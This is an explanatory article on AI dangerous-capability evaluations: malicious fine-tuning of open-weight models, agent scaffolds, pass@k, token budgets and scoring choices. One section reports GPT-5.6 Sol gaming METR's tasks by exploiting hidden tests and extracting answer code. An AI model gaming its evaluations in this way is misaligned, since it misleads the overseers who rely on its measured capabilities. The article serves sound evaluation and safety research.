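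Another objection is that a helpful-only model is dangerous because someone might steal it. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so they would have to make a helpful-only version specially for the tests. Bowen and colleagues propose strict security to manage this risk. Leading developers now seem to accept the risk. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions from different points in training, as well as safety-trained versions and the final release candidate.

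### Making a model more dangerous on purpose

A helpful-only model shows what someone could get by removing the refusals. An attacker with enough skill and money could go further and train the model to be better at the harmful task. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

A developer loses control of an open-weight model once it is released. Users can run it without filters, train away its refusals, teach it new skills and share the result, and nobody can monitor them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million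 times a month. Safeguards built into a model don't solve the problem either. Even if they withstand thousands of steps of harmful training, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome them.

The released version of an open-weight model is only a starting point for testing, because users can modify it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of changes that a malicious user could make. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking.

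Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, who could train an existing model further but not build a similar one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology problems and web research, and another on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges. They used OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than anything most attackers have.

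They compared the results mainly with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and worse on the other three. In further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. Most of the improvement from fine-tuning came from the model no longer refusing and from its better use of a web browser.

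The hacking version improved on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error and scored three percentage points below o3. Without help, none of the models could complete any of the exercises that required breaking into a simulated network. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as mismanaging its time, misusing tools and giving up too early. This fits METR's second lesson, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software.

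OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold even after this training. Wallace and colleagues also judged that the model added little to the danger from open-weight models that were already available. Their conclusion is stronger because they did not fine-tune the other models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But they also warn about relying on such comparisons, because a series of releases could cross a threshold even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

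This is much better evidence than a test of the released version would have been. There are still ways in which it could understate the danger:

- OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and the researchers did not try putting it back. They did find that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without the same filtering, which suggests that an attacker would not gain much quickly this way.
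- The tools around the model were simple.
- The study left out better-funded groups. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on.

The margin in biology was also thin. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the case for rating these models below High depended heavily on the fourth, which involves finding errors in laboratory procedures. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them.

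METR's review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and counts five of the urgent ones as carried out. One was to report how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability. OpenAI also gave the model more training on the kind of task in the fourth test. But the review was limited. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, did not ask METR whether to release the model, and had the right to approve what METR published.

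Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, counting one per organization, and found that only gpt-oss came with a published test of this kind. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

The same test can matter for models that stay on a company's servers, because some companies let customers fine-tune them. Bowen and colleagues found that Google placed no restrictions on the data customers could use to fine-tune Gemini 1.5, so a customer could have trained away its refusals without downloading the model.

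## Choosing the tools, the attempts and the computing budget

Once a developer has a version of the model that will attempt dangerous tasks, it still has to decide whether the model can reason before answering, which software the model can use, how many tries it gets and how long each try can last. A model that fails may lack the ability, or one of these restrictions may have prevented it from succeeding.

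### Meta's test and Google's rerun

GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%, which Barnett and Thiergart cite, comes from two experiments in 2024. In April, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of cybersecurity tests that included exploiting flaws in small programs. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) generated most of these programs at random so models could not have memorized the solutions during training.

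In the buffer overflow tests, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for its input, and the model has to write an input that overruns that memory and changes a neighbouring value. The model gets half a mark for changing the value and a full mark for changing it to a number in the required range. In the memory corruption tests, the model has to find an input that crashes the program.

The model received the program's source code and had to reply with only the input. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on buffer overflows and 0.16 on memory corruption. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models in their current state "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

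Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) published a rerun of Meta's test. They work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undiscovered flaws in software, and they thought Meta's format was unrealistically hard. They had built a scaffold called Naptime that lets a model work as human researchers do, by forming a guess, testing it and revising it, often many times. The model could reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Software then checked whether its answer worked. The model got up to 20 separate attempts, each with up to 16 steps.

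The table compares Meta's bare format with Naptime. The memory corruption scores come from a corrected version of the test.

| Test and model | Bare answer, 1 attempt | Bare answer, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
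| Buffer overflow: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Memory corruption: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Memory corruption: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

### What made the difference

On buffer overflows, most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from the Naptime scaffold. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts without it scored 0.20. That 0.20 consisted entirely of half marks, which the model earned because its answers varied so much in length that some happened to overflow the buffer by the right amount. Glazunov and Brand expected this kind of success to level off at around 0.50, however many attempts the model got.

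Naptime added reasoning, tools and feedback all at once, so the results don't let us tell which mattered most. "One attempt" also means something different in the two formats, because with Naptime the model can try an input, see what happens and try another within the same attempt. Some of the apparent benefit of the tools may come from these extra tries.

On the memory corruption tests, by contrast, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score only from 0.26 to 0.32 and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.27 to 0.22. Naptime clearly improved these models' results only when they had many attempts. One likely reason is that a model with more tools has more ways to go wrong. It has to request the code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, and a mistake at any step can ruin the attempt. A developer that gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one attempt with tools and one without would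 have concluded that the tools were useless.

Two smaller changes also had large effects:

- **The wording of the prompt.** Meta's prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on buffer overflows over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The model had been failing largely because it didn't know what the task was.
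- **The detection of crashes.** Some memory errors do damage without visibly crashing a program. Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that stops the program when such an error occurs. GPT-4 Turbo's score for a bare answer doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 on the original memory corruption tasks, although nothing about the model or its prompt had changed.

Glazunov and Brand also found a mistake that inflated the models' scores. Many of the memory corruption programs contained a check that crashed the program whenever it read an unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. Removing the check cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. An evaluator who gets a much higher score than the developer should therefore read some of the successful attempts before concluding that the developer missed an ability.

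The models had not reached their limit when the main experiment stopped. On the original memory corruption tasks, doubling the number of attempts to 40 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.68. Keeping 20 attempts but doubling the steps in each raised it from 0.60 to 0.76.

Glazunov and Brand still saw little practical threat. They thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Every test contains a flaw that the model can reach by typing an input, whereas much of the work in real research is finding where to look in a large, complicated system.

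Their view of the models of 2024 was thus fairly close to Meta's, but Meta's test was poor evidence for it because the conditions were too restrictive for a low score to show that a model wasn't dangerous. The tasks were also too simple for a high score to show that it was. Bhatt and colleagues had written that models would have made a significant breakthrough if they could reliably solve these challenges, but when GPT-4 Turbo solved every buffer overflow challenge within ten attempts, the experts who got it to do so did not see a breakthrough.

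Meta used the bare format again in July 2024, when it launched Llama 3 405B. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 3*, reported that the model beat GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting small programs but had no breakthrough ability. They acknowledged that Naptime had improved results with tools and a scaffold, but left these for future work. In a separate test, Llama 3 models tried to carry out a ransomware attack on a Windows computer. Across 85 runs, every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. Wan and colleagues judged the risk low, though they had not tried prompts that ask a model to reason or plan, and noted that a user who put in more work might do better. Disclosing these limits helped readers but did not strengthen the negative result. Scaffolds continued to make a difference with later models, as the security company XBOW reported for GPT-5 in 2025.

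### Counting several attempts

Evaluators usually call the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds pass@k. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50.

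This formula works for a single task, but it can be badly wrong for an average over many tasks. On the corrected memory corruption test, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.32 in one attempt with Naptime. From that average, the formula predicts near-certain success within 20 attempts, but the actual score was 0.55. The model probably solved some problems often and others almost never. For example, if it solved half the problems 64% of the time and the other half never, it would average 0.32 in one attempt and about 0.50 in 20.

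Evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from the runs they have. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so its pass@1 is 30%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252,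 or about 92%. With only ten runs, both figures have a wide margin of error. Putting 30% into the simpler formula gives only 83%, because that formula underestimates pass@5 on average when *p* is itself an estimate.

A developer can therefore report either 30% or 92% from the same ten runs. If a system card gives only one figure without the number of attempts, readers can't tell what that figure means.

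Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, having given the model one attempt at each task. In 2025 it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and the result was about 0.72. If 0.15 were the model's chance of success on each attempt, eight independent attempts would be enough to raise the score to about 0.72. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten.

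### When one attempt is the fair measure

The fair number of attempts to allow in a test depends on how serious the consequences of a failed attempt would be in real use and whether the person using the model could tell which attempt worked.

Someone attacking a program can often practise on their own copy, where failed attempts have few consequences and the attacker can see when one works. A fair test therefore allows many attempts. The same is true of much AI research, where a company can run ten versions of an experiment and keep the best. This makes DeepMind's second score a better guide to what the model could contribute than its first.

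Breaking into a defended network is different because a failed attempt may set off an alarm. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts. The pass@5 result is informative about poorly defended networks, but even the 30% figure may be too high for a well-defended one.

One attempt can also be a fair test when the user can't recognize the right answer. Suppose a novice asks a model ten times how to fix a failed laboratory step and gets nine wrong answers and one right one. Pass@10 counts this as a success, but the novice might need weeks to try the answers one by one, while an expert might spot the right one immediately. A developer should therefore choose the number of attempts to suit a particular attacker.

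In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback on correctness improves models' results. Six models could submit repeated answers to the same question, and after each answer they received either feedback on whether it was right or only confirmation that it was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Real users would rarely have someone to check a model's answers to expert questions, so a score with this feedback could exaggerate the danger. The feedback is more realistic for a hacking task because the attacker can see whether the attack worked.

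Even the 9.3-point figure may be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks. On a medical benchmark, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small trial suggested that another AI model could recover much of this loss on some benchmarks by choosing the best answer.

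### What happens when the budget runs out

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. Evaluators usually set a token budget, a limit on how many tokens a model can use before the attempt ends. The budget covers the model's reasoning, its commands and the output it reads from its tools. Without a limit, a model could continue for days on a task it will never solve.

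When the budget runs out, evaluators record a failure, even if the model was about to succeed. Suppose a model would solve ten tasks after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 45 and 80 million tokens. It would score 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, 50% with 10 million and 90% with 50 million.

A graph of these scores against the budget can't fall, because a task that the model has solved stays solved. If the graph is still rising where the test stops, the score shows only the least that the model can do, because it counts unfinished tasks as failures along with tasks that are beyond the model.

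Until late 2025, most models soon got stuck on cybersecurity tasks, so evaluators could stop them early without losing much. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI ran the study with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

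AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer that stopped at 2 million would therefore report a sixth of the score the model could reach at 50 million. The increase works out to roughly 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings, so a budget of 100 million would bring the score to about 35%. This trend can't continue indefinitely, since no score can pass 100%.

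The pattern was even clearer on The Last Ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI had tested took over the whole network with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million could have truthfully reported that every model failed. In the April test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps with up to 100 million tokens and was still making progress at that limit.

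### Why the longest tasks suffer most

Tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. AISI compared the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The results varied a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields.

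A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. These often matter most in a dangerous capability evaluation, because real attacks can take days or weeks. A model can do very well on short exercises but have too small a budget to finish longer ones.

The computing budget has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI used a reliability of 80%. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier of AISI's fitted trend, the same increase raised it from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's set, which takes 12 hours.

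Small budgets can also hide how fast models are improving. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same small budget for years, perhaps to compare its models fairly, may miss much of the improvement between them.

Even a small budget will do if the tasks are easy enough. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had moved well above AISI's trend, succeeding in nearly all their attempts at the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI needed harder tests. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted any way to break in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*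 (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cybersecurity safeguards off, broke in on all 12 runs. A larger budget would not have changed the conclusion for that model and that network.

### When more tokens don't help

Larger budgets make little difference on some tests. McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual budget with a much larger one. They also tested whether models did better with one long attempt or ten short ones sharing the same total budget.

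| What the benchmark tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Further gain from splitting it into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
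| Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the mathematics benchmark had only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On the medical benchmark, longer attempts hardly helped, but ten separate attempts helped more than on any other benchmark. An evaluator who only extended the attempts would have wrongly concluded that extra computing power was useless on this benchmark.

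Splitting the budget can also lower a model's score, because each attempt may be too short to finish the task. Three of the newest models did worse on the mathematics problems with ten short attempts than with one long one. Evaluators can't assume that one way of dividing the budget will suit every test or every model.

A graph that levels off is better evidence of a model's limits than one that is still rising, but it isn't conclusive, because the scaffold may limit the number of turns or handle memory so badly that the model loses the record of what it has already tried. McFadyen and colleagues found that both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off on The Last Ones. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, a later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI tested in April, levelled off because it was already completing most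 of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues also offer a simple way to check whether a score is still rising. They subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide the difference by log₁₀(2), or about 0.30. This gives the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold larger budget at its current rate of improvement. If a model scores 27% with 25 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the result is 10 points, so the score is still rising quickly. They treat anything below 1 point as levelling off. Developers can do this check without extra runs, because a full-budget run already shows what the model had solved halfway through.

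### How much testing costs

Developers can afford larger budgets for individual attempts. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost about $3,550, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. The longest tests cost much more. In one test, where models must rebuild existing programs from scratch, a model used up to a billion tokens.

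Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, this cost is high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can use the lowest point to avoid wasting money.

The cheapest budget may be too small to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testing at that budget shows what an attacker could do economically, but a state or a wealthy criminal group might pay ten times as much for one success against a valuable target. Token prices also keep falling, so a hobbyist may be able to afford an attack that only a government would have paid for when the model came out a few years earlier. If the developer released the model for download, people may still be running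 copies of it by then.

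## Choosing how to score the results

Two people can score the same test runs and reach opposite conclusions. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting. Its warning level is 80%, the consensus score of human experts. GPT-5.4 refused to answer some of the questions fully. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it scored 65% if those answers counted as wrong and 83.8% if they counted as right. The model's real knowledge was probably in between, so we can't tell from this test whether it was above or below 80%. OpenAI now reports both figures for this test.

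### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, at the time OpenAI's newest model, and tried to estimate its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it has paid skilled people to find out how long the task takes. It runs the model six times on each task, marks each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

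chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol made scoring hard by cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

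The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

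METR trusted none of these figures. The first depends on how many cheating runs METR caught, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can also change how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is at least nine times as long as any task in the set, and METR considers even estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

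METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This evidence is weaker than a measurement, because the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's report, and because extrapolating from a trend can miss a model that departs from it. But the conclusion is plausible, since full automation would have been an enormous jump from the other models of the time.

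OpenAI made the stronger claim that the model was below even its High threshold for self-improvement, and it had to rely on its own tests to support that claim. In its system card, OpenAI said that METR did not consider the time horizon robust, but it left out all three figures. Five months later, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

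### Whether cheating should count

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task in four runs, fails in three and cheats in the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard the runs where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the test isn't meant to measure cheating. A company that wants to automate its research needs experiments that work, and a model that has copied the answer hasn't shown that it can produce them. But the rule also treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, when it may have cheated because that was quicker. A model that could solve every task honestly but prefers to cheat would look very weak under this rule, and therefore safe.

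Discarding the runs avoids that assumption, but it gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes failures and raises the score. Ignoring refused questions causes the same kind of problem.

Another argument for counting cheating as success is that finding a hole in a test may itself show a dangerous skill. A model that uses an exploit to expose a hidden test has done a small piece of hacking, and an evaluator who wants to know whether it could break out of its developer's controls should take that seriously. But this doesn't show that the model can do 20 hours of programming without cheating, so giving it full credit for a 20-hour task exaggerates its time horizon. Publishing all three figures, as METR does, seems best, provided that someone also examines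 the cheating runs as evidence about hacking.

Scoring in cybersecurity tests can also exclude unexpected successes. In ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges that OpenAI used on GPT-5.6, the model gets a description of a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The attack counts only if an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can exploit a given flaw. But a model that broke in through a different flaw, perhaps one nobody knew about, would score zero on that challenge, even though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw it used.

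ExploitGym also gives no credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, another test in the same system card, checks for 16 steps toward a complete attack and combines the steps the model achieved across five runs. A model that always got stuck just before the end would score zero under ExploitGym's rule and very well under ExploitBench's.

### The curve behind the number

A model's measured time horizon depends on how the results are analysed, even when cheating isn't an issue. When METR (2026) reanalysed its results for Claude Opus 4.6 without the tasks whose text was publicly available, the time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Most of the drop came from leaving out a few research tasks on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

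METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6, which had occasionally failed very easy tasks, passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit failures on easy tasks only by flattening the whole curve. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

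In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried would lower them further. The choice of tasks matters more than any of this, and often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. One of the method's main authors has also warned that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

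### When every run fails

Developers often cite repeated test failures as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of failing ten independent runs in a row, by the formula behind pass@k.

Evaluators can turn this around and ask how high the success rate could be, given that they saw no successes. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means finding the rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05 gives:

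*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

So ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with them | Chance that a model with a 10% success rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Less than 0.01% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Practically zero |

Even 100 failures in a row may not be very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. They are consistent with a 3% success rate, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

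Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol included nine challenges at its highest difficulty level, Elite, and the model solved none of them. If those nine are a fair sample, the model could still solve up to 28% of Elite challenges, though the result is evidence against it solving most of them.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve the problem. Ten runs at each of six tasks make 60 runs, but the evaluators have still tested the model on only six tasks. If the model lacks a tool that one task requires, it will fail all ten runs of that task for the same reason. METR allows for this by recalculating its estimates many times with different random selections of task families, then tasks, then runs. This is a large part of why its intervals are so wide.

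### OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4

Trials with human participants have the same problem with small numbers, and the choice of analysis can determine the main finding reported. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of whether GPT-4 helped people find the information needed to create a biological threat. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the dispute about the trial's statistics applies equally to newer trials.

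OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 experts with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of the experts and half of the students to use GPT-4 and the internet, and gave the rest only the internet, which made four groups of 25. The experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

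Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of the agent. An outside expert marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the marks. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

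Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The more differences they test, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests, such as five tasks in each of two groups, the threshold for each difference drops from 5% to 0.5%.

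In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought OpenAI should have done exactly that. He argued that the correction is for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one test. He suspected that OpenAI had made an honest mistake that led it to underreport the danger.

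The correction is defensible because OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups. Without a correction, it would probably have found a significant result somewhere even if GPT-4 were useless. Picking total accuracy after seeing that it gives a significant result also lets the analyst choose the answer. A correction is appropriate for finding out which stages GPT-4 helped with, but Marcus is right that it's inappropriate for finding out whether GPT-4 helped overall. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming one main measure before the trial, which Marcus recommended doing in a repeat with more experts.

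The correction also made a real effect much easier to miss. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores on some task by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. With 25 people in each group, a test at the 5% level would detect this a little over half the time. A test at the 0.5% level would detect it only about one time in five. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It also wrote that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms, but that missing a real danger may be far worse in this field.

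"Not significant" therefore meant that the trial could not reliably distinguish the improvement from chance, not that there was no uplift. Some readers missed this distinction. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, though its text said only that there was no strong effect, and its author later added a note about Marcus's objection. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants.

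Critics can overread small numbers too. Marcus noted that on formulation, the fourth of the five tasks, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, against 1 of the 25 without it. He described this as experts being four times more likely to succeed, but only five people reached that score. If GPT-4 had made no difference, at least four of those five would still have been in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing the same way. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not as independent as five coin flips.

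The trial gives some evidence that GPT-4 modestly helped experts find and write down information, but nobody in the trial tried to make anything. It also can't show whether experts benefited more than students, because the two groups used different versions of the model.

### Averages that hide the worst result

Irregular also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the rest of FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for undiscovered flaws in current software and hardware and try to exploit them. The model solved only 19 of 197 challenges (just under 10%), but those 19 included serious flaws in widely used systems. One let people with read-only access to a popular database change and delete its data. Another let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system.

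OpenAI disclosed these findings next to the average, and said that its earlier model GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws. If it had published only the average, readers would have learned how often the model fails but not what it can do when it succeeds. An attacker may need only one success, so the most dangerous single result can matter more than the average.

An average success rate can also hide the fact that a model is completely reliable at some tasks. METR found that GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, which means that it succeeded about half the time overall on tasks that take people that long. But its results varied widely from task to task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If these tasks were attacks, a developer could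 report a 50% success rate for a model that carried out about a third of them every time.

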